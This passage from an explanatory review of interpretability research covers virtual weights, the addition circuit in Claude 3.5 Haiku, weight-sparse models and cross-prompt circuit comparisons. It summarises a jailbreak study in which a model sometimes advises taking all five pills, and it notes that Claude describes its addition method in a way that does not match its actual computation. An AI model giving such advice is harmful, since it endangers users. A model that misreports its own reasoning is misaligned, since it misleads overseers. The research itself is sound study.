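For board games, E[1(a(t) > 0) · a(s)] is 10 × 3 / 1,000 = 0.03, and multiplying by the virtual weight gives 0.06. For TWERA, E[a(t) · a(s)] is 10 × 2 × 3 / 1,000 = 0.06. Dividing this by E[a(t)], which is 0.04, gives 1.5, and multiplying by the virtual weight gives 3.

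As intended, the weighting reduced the tax law feature's virtual weight from the largest positive value to zero. In the 18-layer model, it also removed many unrelated concepts from the game feature's top connections and kept ultimate frisbee.

But the "game already named" feature also scores zero, even though its connection is real. The target is off on those tokens because this feature suppresses it. The 2032 feature scores zero because no text in the sample activates it, although its connection would matter a great deal once that year arrived. The scores alone don't distinguish these two connections from noise. By contrast, the "inside a sentence" feature scores nearly as high as the board games feature with a tenth of the virtual weight, because it is so active. Ameisen and colleagues found many extremely small virtual weights with high TWERA values, and they acknowledge that the method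 handles inhibition poorly.

The weighting also limits which inputs the connections describe. A virtual weight applies to the replacement model on every input, but ERA and TWERA are averages over a sample, so they describe the distribution that the sample came from.

### How much is left after removing the noise

The one-layer model of Turner and colleagues is small enough for more exact measures. They rewrote its 2.9 million parameters as about 331 million virtual weights among tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs. For each weight they then estimated its effectiveness, meaning how much it changes the model's output probabilities. For a weight w that goes directly to output token j, this is

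½ · w² · E[s² · p(1 − p)]

where s is the activation of the source and p is the probability of token j. The formula shows why a large weight can be harmless. If w is 2 and s is 1, the effectiveness is 0.42 when p is 0.3, but only 0.0002 when p is 0.0001. Other parts of the model make "utions" so improbable after "IN" that the weight hardly matters. For a sample of weights they also measured helpfulness, which is how much the prediction error rises when the weight is removed.

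Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the model's loss by only about 0.01, from a starting value of 3.38. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Most of the virtual weights can therefore be removed with little effect on the loss. However, close to half of the sampled weights were at least slightly helpful on average. Turner and colleagues estimate that preserving 90% of the total helpfulness would require keeping about 2.4% of the weights. That is 8 million connections, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original one-layer model.

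They conclude that identifying interference is necessary for reading a model's general circuits but not sufficient, and that the next step is to find better units than the current features. One of their examples shows why the remaining weights would still be hard to read, because the large positive weights alone would suggest the wrong mechanism. A feature that is active on newlines in code has its strongest positive weights from token positions, but a path through attention cancels them almost exactly. The important weights are negative ones from other whitespace tokens. Attention supplies the signal that the text is code, and these negative weights stop the feature from responding to that signal on ordinary spaces.

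### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The other way to avoid interference is to study only features active on one narrow kind of problem. Ameisen and colleagues did this for adding two numbers from 0 to 99. They began with an attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku on the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which the model completes with "95".

The graph has several parallel paths. One computes the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Another path estimates the size of the answer. Features for adding something near 57 activate a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. In the final steps, the model combines the two results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

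The features in the middle of each path are called lookup table features because they connect a pair of inputs to a property of the sum, much as a person remembers that 6 plus 9 ends in 5. The paths do not include the carrying step that children learn at school.

To test the graph, the researchers set groups of features to the negative of their original activations. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 weakened everything on the last-digit path and left the rough-size path mostly intact. The model then output 98 with high confidence, which matches the original tens digit followed by the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, however, not the 92 that the same rule predicts from 6 + 6. Ameisen and colleagues advise caution about "such numerology". The experiment shows that the last digit and the rough size come from separable paths, but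 not what the model computes when one path is damaged.

Interventions on the other path fit the same account. Suppressing the features for the rough size of the inputs weakened the estimate of the sum but did not affect the last-digit path. When the researchers instead suppressed the lookup feature for 6 + 9, the model spread its answers over a range of about five numbers, as expected if it still had the approximate size but had lost the last digit.

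### All 10,000 problems at once

There are only 10,000 ways to choose two numbers from 0 to 99, so Ameisen and colleagues ran the model on all of them. For each feature active at the equals sign, they drew a 100-by-100 grid, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other, and colored each cell by the feature's activation. A feature that responds to one of the two numbers appears as a stripe, a feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band, and a feature for particular last digits appears as evenly spaced dots. For these prompts, the plot completely describes when the feature is active.

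They then took the features that were active on at least ten of the problems and examined the virtual weights between them. The interactive graph of these connections for the 18-layer model has 2,931 features. Most of the connections made sense given the plots of the two features they joined. Features that detect one number feed the lookup features, which feed the sum features. For example, features for saying a number ending in 5 receive input from lookup features for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8. The path found on one prompt is therefore part of a larger network that handles the other last digits in the same way.

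It helps that, by the equals sign, attention has already brought over information about both numbers, so much of the remaining work takes place within one token position, where virtual weights apply. It also helps that the researchers chose features by domain, because weighting connections by co-activation would have discarded those through which one feature inhibits another.

Independent work supports this result. Ameisen and colleagues note that Nikankin and colleagues, who studied neurons instead of transcoder features, also found that language models add by applying rules of thumb about size and last digits in parallel. Kantamneni and Tegmark described addition in terms of repeating patterns in how models represent numbers. Ameisen and colleagues accept that their features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation.

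This is much stronger evidence than one graph. The activations cover every problem, and the weights are the same on all of them. But on plain sums, the interventions that link these weights to the original model were only for 36+59. Repeating them on all 10,000 problems, or a random few hundred, would show whether the original model uses the network wherever the replacement model does.

### A constraint that holds for every input

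One claim from the addition study needs no testing on examples, because it follows from how features work. Suppose a feature receives one contribution from the first number, x, and another from the second number, y. Its preactivation is then

h(x, y) = u(x) + v(y) + c

where c is a constant. Now compare four sums:

h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = u(1) + v(4) + u(2) + v(3) + 2c = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

If the feature is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the terms for both sums are above its threshold. The terms for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 have the same total, so at least one of them must also be above the threshold, which makes the feature active on a sum that isn't 5. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint. It means that no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in a single step.

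Lookup features satisfy the constraint. Suppose u is 1 for numbers ending in 6, v is 1 for numbers ending in 9, both are otherwise 0, and the threshold is 1.5. The feature is active exactly when the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9. Swapping the second numbers of any two such problems gives two more problems that activate the feature, so the constraint holds. A later feature can add up the lookup features for 6 + 9, 7 + 8 and the other pairs to detect every sum ending in 5.

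The argument covers numbers of any size, including untested ones, but it assumes that the feature reads the two numbers separately, before any earlier feature has combined them, and that the attention weights are the same for all four problems. Real models can violate both assumptions. Lindsey and colleagues describe the 6 + 9 feature as responding to the two digits in either order. If so, it would have to be active on 6 + 6 or 9 + 9 too, unless an earlier feature had already combined the numbers or attention had changed. The constraint also applies only to single features, so it rules out a one-step mechanism but does not show which longer one the model uses.

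### Wrong labels and unexpected uses

Even in this simple domain, Ameisen and colleagues misread features when they relied on examples from the training data. They first took the lookup feature for 6 + 9 to be a feature for any sum ending in 5, because a 5 usually came next. The grid showed the error, since a feature for any such sum would also be active on 7 + 8, and this one was not. They also confused rough-size features of different scales, and some features seemed to respond to only a few inputs because those inputs were common in the data. They expect such mistakes to be worse for concepts like refusal, where a model may have dozens of similar features and there is no grid to tell them apart.

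In the examples from ordinary text, Lindsey and colleagues noticed that the 6 + 9 feature was active in many passages that contain no plus sign, which the grid could not have revealed. In a table of astronomical measurements, each observation lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the feature was active where one had begun at minute 6 and would end at minute 45. In a table of costs that rose by $8,970 a row, it was active when the model was about to follow $26,880 with a figure beginning with 35.

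The 6 + 9 feature was also active in academic citations. The journal *Polymer* published its first volume in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. The graph for this citation contained five features that also appear in plain addition, along with others for when the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the 6 + 9 feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model gave the year as 1998 instead of 1995.

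This is good evidence that the model reuses the same step in very different texts. It does not show how often the model does so, since Lindsey and colleagues found the cases by looking at passages where one feature was active. The feature's effect also depends on context. In "(4 + 5) * 3", features for 4 + 5 directly promote the answer "9". Combined with other features that detect an unfinished calculation, they also help produce the correct answer, 27. How the model detects that a citation or a table calls for addition remains unexplained.

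Asking the model how it adds cannot replace this kind of study, because its description may not match its computation. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The graph for its answer to the sum instead showed the same parallel paths as before.

### Why addition is an unusually easy case

The addition study depends on having a complete list of inputs, each with a precise description and a single right answer. Few behaviors that matter for safety are like this. Nobody can list every harmful request, and people disagree about exactly which requests are harmful. A finite list also makes the behavior easy to check without interpretability. Running the prompts shows that the 18-layer model answers 98.6% of the sums correctly and Claude 3.5 Haiku answers all of them. Knowing the mechanism helps explain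 these results and could support a proof over the whole list, but it isn't needed to predict them.

Ameisen and colleagues mostly found connections between features hard to understand without a prompt. Outside arithmetic, they had some success with the features for harmful requests, whose virtual weights showed inputs from features for many specific kinds of harm.

Feature splitting adds to the difficulty, because it divides one concept among many narrow features, each active on only some of the relevant inputs. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders had even narrower features. A general explanation of how the model writes "during" would therefore have to cover many features and all their connections.

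### Splitting the weights themselves

In response, *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) proposed dividing up a model's parameters instead of its activity. If a model has learned that the sky is blue, some direction in the space of all its weights should store that fact. Removing that part of the weights should change the output only when the model uses the fact. The method recovered the known mechanisms of small artificial networks.

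Bushnaq and colleagues ran the largest test so far among these studies, decomposing a small language model. Each part of a weight matrix has the form u·vᵀ, so it responds to one direction v in its input and writes one direction u to its output. They allowed for 38,912 parts, of which about 10,000 were in use and an average of 205 were needed at each token.

These parts showed no sign of splitting. When the researchers varied the number of available parts from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed about the same. With transcoders, the number of features in use grew roughly in line with the number available. The parts don't split because, as described earlier, the model must still work when any combination of the unneeded parts is removed. Without this requirement, a decomposition could contain a separate part for every training example, each reproducing the right output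 on that example alone, which would match the model perfectly but explain nothing. The requirement rules this out because leaving several of these parts switched on at once would ruin the output.

The same requirement could make the explanations general. If one set of parts explains the output on one prompt and another set explains the output on a second, the two sets together should still give the right output on both prompts.

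Virtual weights between transcoder features leave out the attention layers. In one of these layers, Bushnaq and colleagues found a part of the query matrix and a part of the key matrix that were both needed at nearly every token. They used the weights and the usual sign of each part's activity to calculate how strongly the pair raises attention at each distance. The calculated effect was strong for recent tokens and weak or negative for distant ones, across several heads. Removing the query part greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, as expected from the calculation. This connection between different tokens holds well beyond a single prompt.

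The decomposition is still far from exact. When the researchers kept only the parts that the method marked as needed, the model did no better than the original had after 8% to 12% of its training. The "any combination" requirement also fails when a search looks for the most damaging ways to remove parts marked as unneeded. The divergence from the original output, where 0 would be a perfect match, was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues do not want complete robustness, since a search can also exploit harmless interference, but they don't know how much is enough for explanations of single prompts to be combined. According to Turner and colleagues, virtual weights between such parts would also suffer from interference.

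### Training models with few connections

A different approach is to train a model with few connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers at OpenAI on Python code while forcing most of their weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task while the rest of the model was held at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall accuracy.

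One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The full circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head later uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the mark's type from the second neuron. The main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, including the 9 in the circuit, so the researchers think someone could have found this mechanism from the weights alone, without knowing the task.

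Their study of nested lists is a better test of generality, because they used the circuit to predict mistakes on new inputs. The model averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, and closes the list with two brackets instead of one if the average is above a cutoff. As an invented example, suppose the cutoff is 0.2. Two open brackets in eight tokens give an average of 0.25, so the model correctly writes two closing brackets. In a list of 40 tokens, the same two brackets give only 0.05, so we would expect the model to write one by mistake.

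The full model did make this mistake on long lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. The full model also wrote two brackets after a flat list when the researchers put unmatched open brackets in a comment before it. The explanation was found on one set of inputs and correctly predicted failures on another, which is closer to what safety research needs than a description of familiar cases.

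The main components of the bracket circuit, however, have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the researchers doubt that anyone could easily trace the circuit without examples of the task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. But a weight with a clear role in one circuit can have a different role in another, so an explanation based on one task may be incomplete. Turner and colleagues cite a replication by Drori in which the small circuits of weight-sparse models were sometimes unfaithful to what the models computed.

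Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to build frontier models this way. They have begun to train sparse models alongside existing ordinary ones, with learned translations between the two at each layer. In one test, they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the ordinary model, which had four layers. The ordinary model then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. They describe these results as preliminary.

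## Matching and combining graphs across many prompts

Outside narrow domains such as addition, researchers have had little success reading general mechanisms from virtual weights. Another way to support a general claim is to build attribution graphs for many prompts and look for what recurs. Listing the features that appear in every graph is the simplest method, but feature splitting often leaves the list short or empty.

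### How splitting hides a shared mechanism

The twelve "during" prompts are an extreme case, since no feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku was active on all twelve. Training a larger transcoder to get more accurate graphs may also make the graphs harder to match, because larger transcoders have narrower features.

Suppose a model represents "something that takes time" whenever it is about to write "during". A small transcoder might have one feature for this, while a larger one has four separate ones for wars, illnesses, matches and ceremonies. If prompts are spread evenly over the four topics, two random prompts have a one in four chance of activating the same feature. For twelve random prompts, the chance is about one in four million, even though the model does the same thing every time.

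The model might also write "during" for different reasons on different prompts, in which case there would be no shared mechanism. The list of shared features could be empty in either case, so an empty list doesn't show which is true.

### One question in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues measured the overlap across three prompts that asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups they labeled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs.

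Pruning could easily produce such a gap, because a feature near the influence threshold may fall just above it in one graph and just below it in another. If all 20 features were active on every prompt and each had an independent 80% chance of surviving pruning in each graph, about 10 would survive in all three graphs (20 × 0.8³). With ten prompts, only about 2 would survive in every graph (20 × 0.8¹⁰).

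The number of features common to all the pruned graphs is a lower bound on how many concepts the prompts share, because pruning removes some features that were active on every prompt and feature splitting makes one concept look like several.

The overlap in features between graphs is a lower bound on shared mechanism only if the shared features play the same role on each prompt. A mechanism also includes the connections between features, and the same feature can have different effects in different contexts. For example, the features for 4 + 5 can lead to the answer "9" or serve as a step toward 27. To show that a mechanism recurs, researchers need to find the same connections on each prompt and get similar results when they intervene.

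The antonym graphs lack a crucial connection because the antonym features seem to lead to "large" by changing where attention heads read, which the method holds fixed. The best evidence for a shared mechanism comes from interventions. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the antonym features in all three languages with synonym features from an English prompt, and the model gave a suitable synonym in each language. They had to inject the features at well above their usual strength, and used six times, but the answer switched at about the same point in every language, roughly four times the usual strength.

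Replacing the size features of "small" with temperature features from an English prompt about "hot" also made the model give the opposite of "hot" in each language. Features found on one prompt therefore had the expected effect on others. This is much stronger evidence than overlap, but the experiment covered only one type of question and two adjectives.

For a broader sample, the researchers translated paragraphs on many topics and compared the active features. For each pair of languages and each layer, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. In the middle layers, translations shared a far larger fraction of their features than unrelated paragraphs did, while features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language. Translations also shared more features in Haiku than in a smaller model. The experiment counted features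 without tracing the connections between them, so it shows that shared concepts are widespread but doesn't establish the same for mechanisms.

### Grouping neurons by their causes and effects

One response to splitting is to compare groups of features, called supernodes, instead of single features. Researchers at first made supernodes by hand for each graph, so those from different graphs were not always comparable. Arora and colleagues form their groups from a whole set of prompts. Their main experiments use the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, which don't split the way features do in larger transcoders.

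The method first calculates an attribution profile for each neuron on each prompt. One part of the profile lists how much each prompt token contributed to the neuron's activation, and the other lists how much the neuron contributed to the logits of the most likely next tokens.

To compare two neurons, the researchers compute the cosine similarity a between the input parts of the profiles and the similarity b between the output parts, and count negative values as zero. The combined score is the harmonic mean, 2ab / (a + b). If a is 0.9 and b is 0.3, the score is 0.54 / 1.2 = 0.45. If the two neurons push the output in opposite directions, b is zero and so is the score, however similar their inputs are. The researchers average the scores over the prompts whose graphs contain both neurons, and a clustering algorithm then sorts the neurons into a chosen number of groups.

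Averaging only over shared prompts reduces the damage from pruning, but it wouldn't solve splitting if someone applied the method to transcoder features. Two features that never appear in the same graph get a score of zero. The "wars" and "illnesses" features from the earlier example could be grouped together only if other features resembled both.

A language model then writes a description of each group from its profile. A second model tries to predict the profile's values from the description and the prompts, plus the candidate next tokens when it predicts outputs. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. For eight groups that people had made for the Dallas circuit, the best of 20 descriptions scored 0.77 on average for inputs and 0.81 for outputs. A human expert's descriptions scored 0.78 and 0.65. The scores come from the same prompts that the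 descriptions were based on, so they don't show whether the descriptions would fit new prompts.

Arora and colleagues also applied the method to a jailbreak. In the original prompt, a hurried user has five pills left and can't remember which to take next, and the model sometimes recommends taking all five. An earlier study had produced about 150 variants with similar meanings but different wording, and the share of harmful replies ranged from 0% to 88.5% across them. Arora and colleagues traced all the variants and sorted the neurons into 20 groups. They then removed or doubled one group at a time on the original prompt. Without these changes, the model gave harmful advice in 28% of 50 replies to that prompt.

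| Group, as labeled by a language model | Correlation with harmful replies across variants | Harmful replies, group removed | Harmful replies, group doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | +0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| Medication safety deflection | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| Urgent medication reminders | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | +0.24 | 56% | 38% |

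The interventions agree with the correlations for the first two groups. The "ridiculous" group, which responds to that word in the user's complaint, is stronger on the variants that produce more harmful advice, and doubling it on the original prompt also produces more harmful advice.

The other three groups give reason for caution. The label and correlation of the "medication safety deflection" group both suggest that it prevents harmful replies, but removing it eliminated such replies. A group's correlation with an outcome across 150 prompts can therefore suggest the opposite of its causal effect. Researchers also intervened only on the original prompt, so even the two successful groups might behave differently on other variants.

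### Testing groups with swaps between prompts

Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, start with the graph for one prompt and vary the wording to learn what each feature does. For the Dallas question, a language model writes a few short probe prompts about its concepts, such as "A state in the United States is Texas". Birardi and Paulo then record where each feature in the graph is most active on every probe.

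Fixed rules turn these records into labels. A feature that consistently peaks on one content word is named after that word. A feature from the later layers that peaks on words such as "is" and "the" is labeled as promoting a nearby content word. One feature in Gemma 2 2B was active on "is" in the Dallas question and could have been mistaken for a detector of that word. On the probes it also peaked on "the" and "as", usually just before "capital", so it was named "Say (capital)". Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

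Birardi and Paulo tested the supernodes by swapping them between prompts that used the same sentence pattern with different places. For example, on a question about Fort Wayne, they suppressed Indiana features and added features from the graph for a city in Minnesota, to change the answer from Indianapolis to Saint Paul. They counted a swap as a success if the first piece of the new answer appeared in the model's continuation.

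The researchers had developed their rules on a few pilot circuits. They then applied the same rules to three other kinds of two-step question, with these success rates:

| Question | Pairs | Groups chosen for each pair | Same groups for all pairs | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 43.6% | 0.7% |
| Authors, from a character | 90 | 77.8% | 66.7% | 0.0% |
| Founders, from a product | 132 | 41.7% | 34.1% | 7.6% |
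| Painters' first names | 90 | 18.9% | 6.7% | 1.1% |

The first percentage is generous because it counts a pair as a success if any of seven combinations of groups worked, and because the researchers searched for a suitable strength when a swap failed. The second uses the best single combination at one strength. Random features almost never worked for capitals or authors, even with the same search over strengths, so the groups do capture something that carries over between prompts.

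Many successful swaps included features that directly promote the new answer, so they could work even if the model never used the state as an intermediate step. Swapping only the state features is a better test, and it succeeded for 24.1% of pairs. Swapping only the book features, while leaving the character and author features unchanged, succeeded for 63.3%. These results extend the Sacramento experiment to many more prompts and a smaller model, and provide direct evidence that the later part of the mechanism recurs. The failures are harder to interpret because they could come from poor feature groups, a badly chosen swap strength or a different mechanism.

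The rules worked on new kinds of question, but the researchers made new groups for every graph instead of reusing old ones. On a French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit", the rules produced incoherent groups until the researchers added French function words. An automatic method can therefore miss a similarity between languages even when a model uses many of the same features for both.

### Annotating a thousand graphs

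Patel and colleagues rely more on a language model, which first describes each feature in Gemma 2 2B using five texts that activate the feature and the output tokens it promotes or suppresses. The language model then sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigns the rest in batches, and merges or drops groups.

The researchers compared the automatic groups with human ones using 15 graphs that people had annotated. They gave a language model the description of a group and ten features, one of which belonged to the group. The model picked the right feature 81% of the time for automatic groups and 67% of the time for human groups of similar size. This tests how coherent the groups are, but not whether they describe the computation. On arithmetic prompts, the labels were too coarse to capture the mechanism other researchers found.

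Annotating a heavily pruned graph automatically costs about five cents, while a researcher takes one to two hours to do it by hand. Patel and colleagues therefore annotated graphs for 1,000 short passages from Wikipedia. Another language model rated how interesting each graph was, and the researchers read the top ten and found two worth presenting. One was the highway example with the river features. In the other, the model was about to name an Academy Award category, and separate groups promoted animation, documentaries and other categories in parallel.

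The researchers held nothing fixed across these passages and did not combine the graphs. The resulting 1,000 separate summaries can suggest hypotheses but can't show how often any mechanism occurs.

One way to combine the graphs would be to count how often each group label appears. This would reduce splitting, because the "wars" and "illnesses" features could both go under "something that takes time". However, two groups with the same label may do different things, so the count would no longer be a lower bound. The labels also depend on the prompt. On the Dallas question, the method may merge features for other Southern states into one group but keep Texas separate, and a question about Georgia would call for different groups.

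### Features that recur for the wrong reasons

Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, look for the features behind a fact by changing the model instead of the prompt. They edit the weights of Gemma 2 2B so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome rather than Paris. Using the same transcoder, they build one graph for the original model and one for the edited model, and check which features appear or disappear after the edit.

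Almost every feature changes a little after an edit. Across 500 such edits, features that were new to the graph made up 94% of it on average. Friedman and Song therefore measure how much features change on prompts about other facts, which the edit should not affect, and keep only the features whose change exceeds the 99th percentile of that background. This filter leaves 14%.

They also offer a way to pool the results over several phrasings of the fact. They give each feature a score Φ(p) on each phrasing p, based on how much its role changed, and discard features that move in opposite directions on different phrasings. The pooled score over m phrasings is

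((1/m) · Σ Φ(p)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ determines whether breadth or strength counts for more. Suppose one feature scores 1 on each of four phrasings, and another scores 4 on one phrasing and 0 on the rest. With ρ = ½, the first gets 1 and the second gets (2/4)² = 0.25. With ρ = 2, the first still gets 1, but the second gets √(16/4) = 2. The breadth setting favors features that recur, but it also penalizes narrow features that each cover one phrasing of the same concept. Friedman and Song released this tool without evaluating it, so there is no evidence yet that pooled rankings are better or that they hold on new phrasings.

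Their tests of unpooled features gave mixed results. On 24 edits, adding the top 5% of appeared features to the unedited model raised the logit of the new answer by 9.98, while adding the same number of the most influential features raised it by 5.90. For suppressing the old answer, their selection was hardly better than choosing by influence.

Friedman and Song also checked which features recurred across 25 edits. One feature, which promotes French word pieces, ranked near the top for four facts, all connected with France, as expected if it helps represent that knowledge. Another ranked near the top for twelve unrelated facts. It sits in the layers where the editing method writes its changes, and Friedman and Song suspect that it reflects the edit itself rather than any fact, which would make it less informative than the French feature even though it recurred more often.

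A similar problem affects the "shared core" that Palit, Draye and colleagues report in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026). They trained linear probes to detect toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness in Gemma 2 2B, then built graphs for 100 prompts per concept, each explaining the probe's score instead of an output token. The graphs differed considerably, but the features that best predicted the probe's score appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature.

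This baseline is easy to beat, because a random feature appears in few graphs. If it appeared in 2% of graphs, a feature six times as common would still be missing from 88% of them. The comparison also favors the chosen features, since a feature has to appear fairly often to be a useful predictor. Choosing the features on one set of prompts and counting them on another would make the result more convincing.

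Some of the recurring features probably reflect the datasets. The most informative sentiment feature appeared in 87 of 100 cases, but it was about equally active on positive and negative film reviews, so it seems to detect the type of text. A feature in 71 of the reasoning graphs responds to comparisons such as "formal or casual", which were common in the reasoning questions but absent from the contrasting set.

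Palit and colleagues found that removing the features specific to the toxicity graphs lowered the average toxicity score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing the next token. But the count across prompts covers only which features are present, so two prompts could use the same core features in different ways and still contribute equally to it.

### Detecting errors from the shape of a graph

Another way around splitting is to ignore which features appear in the graphs and compare only the graphs' overall properties. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues at Meta (2025) tried to detect reasoning errors this way. They had Llama 3.1 8B write out solutions to problems and built a graph for each step. They reduced each graph to a list of numbers, such as how many features were active, how strongly, in which layers, and how densely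 they were connected. They then trained a classifier to predict from these numbers whether the step was correct.

The model, its transcoders and the list of properties stayed fixed across three tasks: Boolean logic, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The table gives the AUROC, which is the chance that the classifier rates a random incorrect step as more likely to be wrong than a random correct one. Guessing would score 50%. The second column gives the score of the best method that did not use graphs.

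| Tested on | Best other method | Trained on logic | Trained on arithmetic | Trained on word problems | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 58.8% | 75.9% | 61.6% | 45.8% | 65.2% |
| Arithmetic | 76.5% | 69.6% | 92.5% | 55.1% | 90.5% |
| Word problems | 62.6% | 44.4% | 57.0% | 70.2% | 70.6% |

Within one task, the classifier did better on new steps than every other method the researchers tried, but it transferred poorly between tasks. The classifier trained on arithmetic scored 92.5% on arithmetic and only 57.0% on word problems, which also require arithmetic. Two of the six transfers were worse than guessing. Training on all three tasks together restored much of the performance, but the training data then included each test task. A developer therefore couldn't rely on such a classifier to catch a kind of error missing from its training data.

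Even on a familiar task, it would have to flag 37% of correct arithmetic steps and 80% of correct steps in word problems to catch 95% of the errors.

Palit and colleagues used the same approach to predict how accurate a probe would be at each layer. The predicted and actual accuracies had a rank correlation of 0.91 on layers left out of the training data. However, the training data included other layers for the same concept, and from the middle of the model onward, graphs for neighboring layers shared about 90% of their features. The test therefore doesn't show whether the predictor would work for a new concept.

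A classifier of this kind can find a pattern across thousands of graphs without identifying a mechanism. Zhao and colleagues had to return to individual features to find one. In one arithmetic problem, (7 × ((5 + 9) + 7)), the model added 5 and 9 correctly but then multiplied 14 by 7 instead of adding 7 first. The classifier flagged the step, and its graph contained a highly active feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set that feature to zero, the model added 7 and reached the right answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. These two repairs are good evidence about what went wrong on those prompts, but they don't show how many other flagged errors had the same causes.

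## Whether different circuits mean different mechanisms

Two prompts can give different graphs either because the model computed its answers differently or because the tracing method picked out different parts of the same mechanism. If the second case is common, researchers who count the graphs containing a mechanism will underestimate how widely the model uses it, and they may describe several mechanisms where there is only one.

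Much of the evidence comes from indirect object identification, a task Wang and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small. The model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the indirect object, "Mary".

The circuits in these studies consist of whole attention heads and MLP layers, not features. An edge between two parts means that one reads what the other wrote to the residual stream. To test a circuit, researchers keep its edges and replace the values passed along all the others with zeros or with values from other prompts. Because the units differ, the results may not apply to attribution graphs.

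### The standard circuit on altered prompts

Researchers often describe the circuit that Wang and colleagues found as following a three-step rule: find the names, drop any name that appears twice, and output the one that remains. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which preceded their study of planning, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tried prompts on which this rule should fail. In one version, they inserted "Mary was happy" between the two clauses, so both names appear twice and the rule leaves no answer. In another, "Mary" appears three times.

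The table shows the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong name, averaged over 200 prompts of each kind.

| Prompts | Whole model | Standard circuit | New circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

GPT-2 still favored the right name, so it wasn't simply following the three-step rule. The standard circuit did even better than the whole model, but only because the researchers' test cut every path by which the repeated "Mary" could reach the heads that detect repetition. Those heads received only the repeated "John", so the circuit always suppressed "John". In the whole model, one of the heads that suppress a name divided its attention between the two repeated names.

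Nainani and colleagues then looked for a new circuit for each kind of altered prompt. Both new circuits contained all 26 heads and all 110 edges of the standard one, plus 10 edges for the second "Mary" and another 10 for the third. The extra edges carry information about the repeated "Mary". The researchers also measured the effect of the model's other heads and found no important new ones, so the reuse isn't just a result of starting from the old circuit. The same parts handled prompts outside the original format, even though the accepted description of what they did was too simple.

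### The same heads with different inputs

Franco and colleagues wrote 3,000 indirect-object prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders. They used the method from their Dallas trace to find a separate circuit for each prompt that the model answered correctly. They compared the circuits by their edges and by the signals on those edges, which direct the heads' attention.

In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear clusters according to which name came first. In Pythia-160M, a similarly small open model, they clustered by wording, such as "working at the store" or "commuting to the store". The circuits in Gemma 2 2B did not divide cleanly by name order or wording.

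One head in GPT-2 copies the right name to the output in both clusters, but it receives very different signals in each. When the indirect object is the second name, four earlier heads mark it with a signal that a language model labeled as the second item in a parallel pair. This signal doesn't help when the indirect object comes first, and the head then relies on more general signals about structure and repetition. Conversely, a head in layer 3 receives nearly the same signals in one cluster as a head in layer 4 receives in the other.

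Similarly, the researchers found that a multilingual model used many of the same heads for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts, but some of the signals were language-specific.

The same head can therefore respond to different information in two circuits, or different heads can respond to the same information. Franco and colleagues did not test whether a circuit traced for one name order would also work for the other, so the clusters alone don't show that GPT-2 has two mechanisms.

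### Different circuits with the same function

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues ran this kind of test on a different task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five words again. The model should continue with the target. The task stays the same whichever words appear, so the researchers could vary how common the words were in the training data. They used four frequency bands and a control condition that drew words from all four.

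They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using three separate samples of words for each of five conditions. Their method, ACDC, goes through a model's edges and removes each one if doing so changes the output by less than a set amount.

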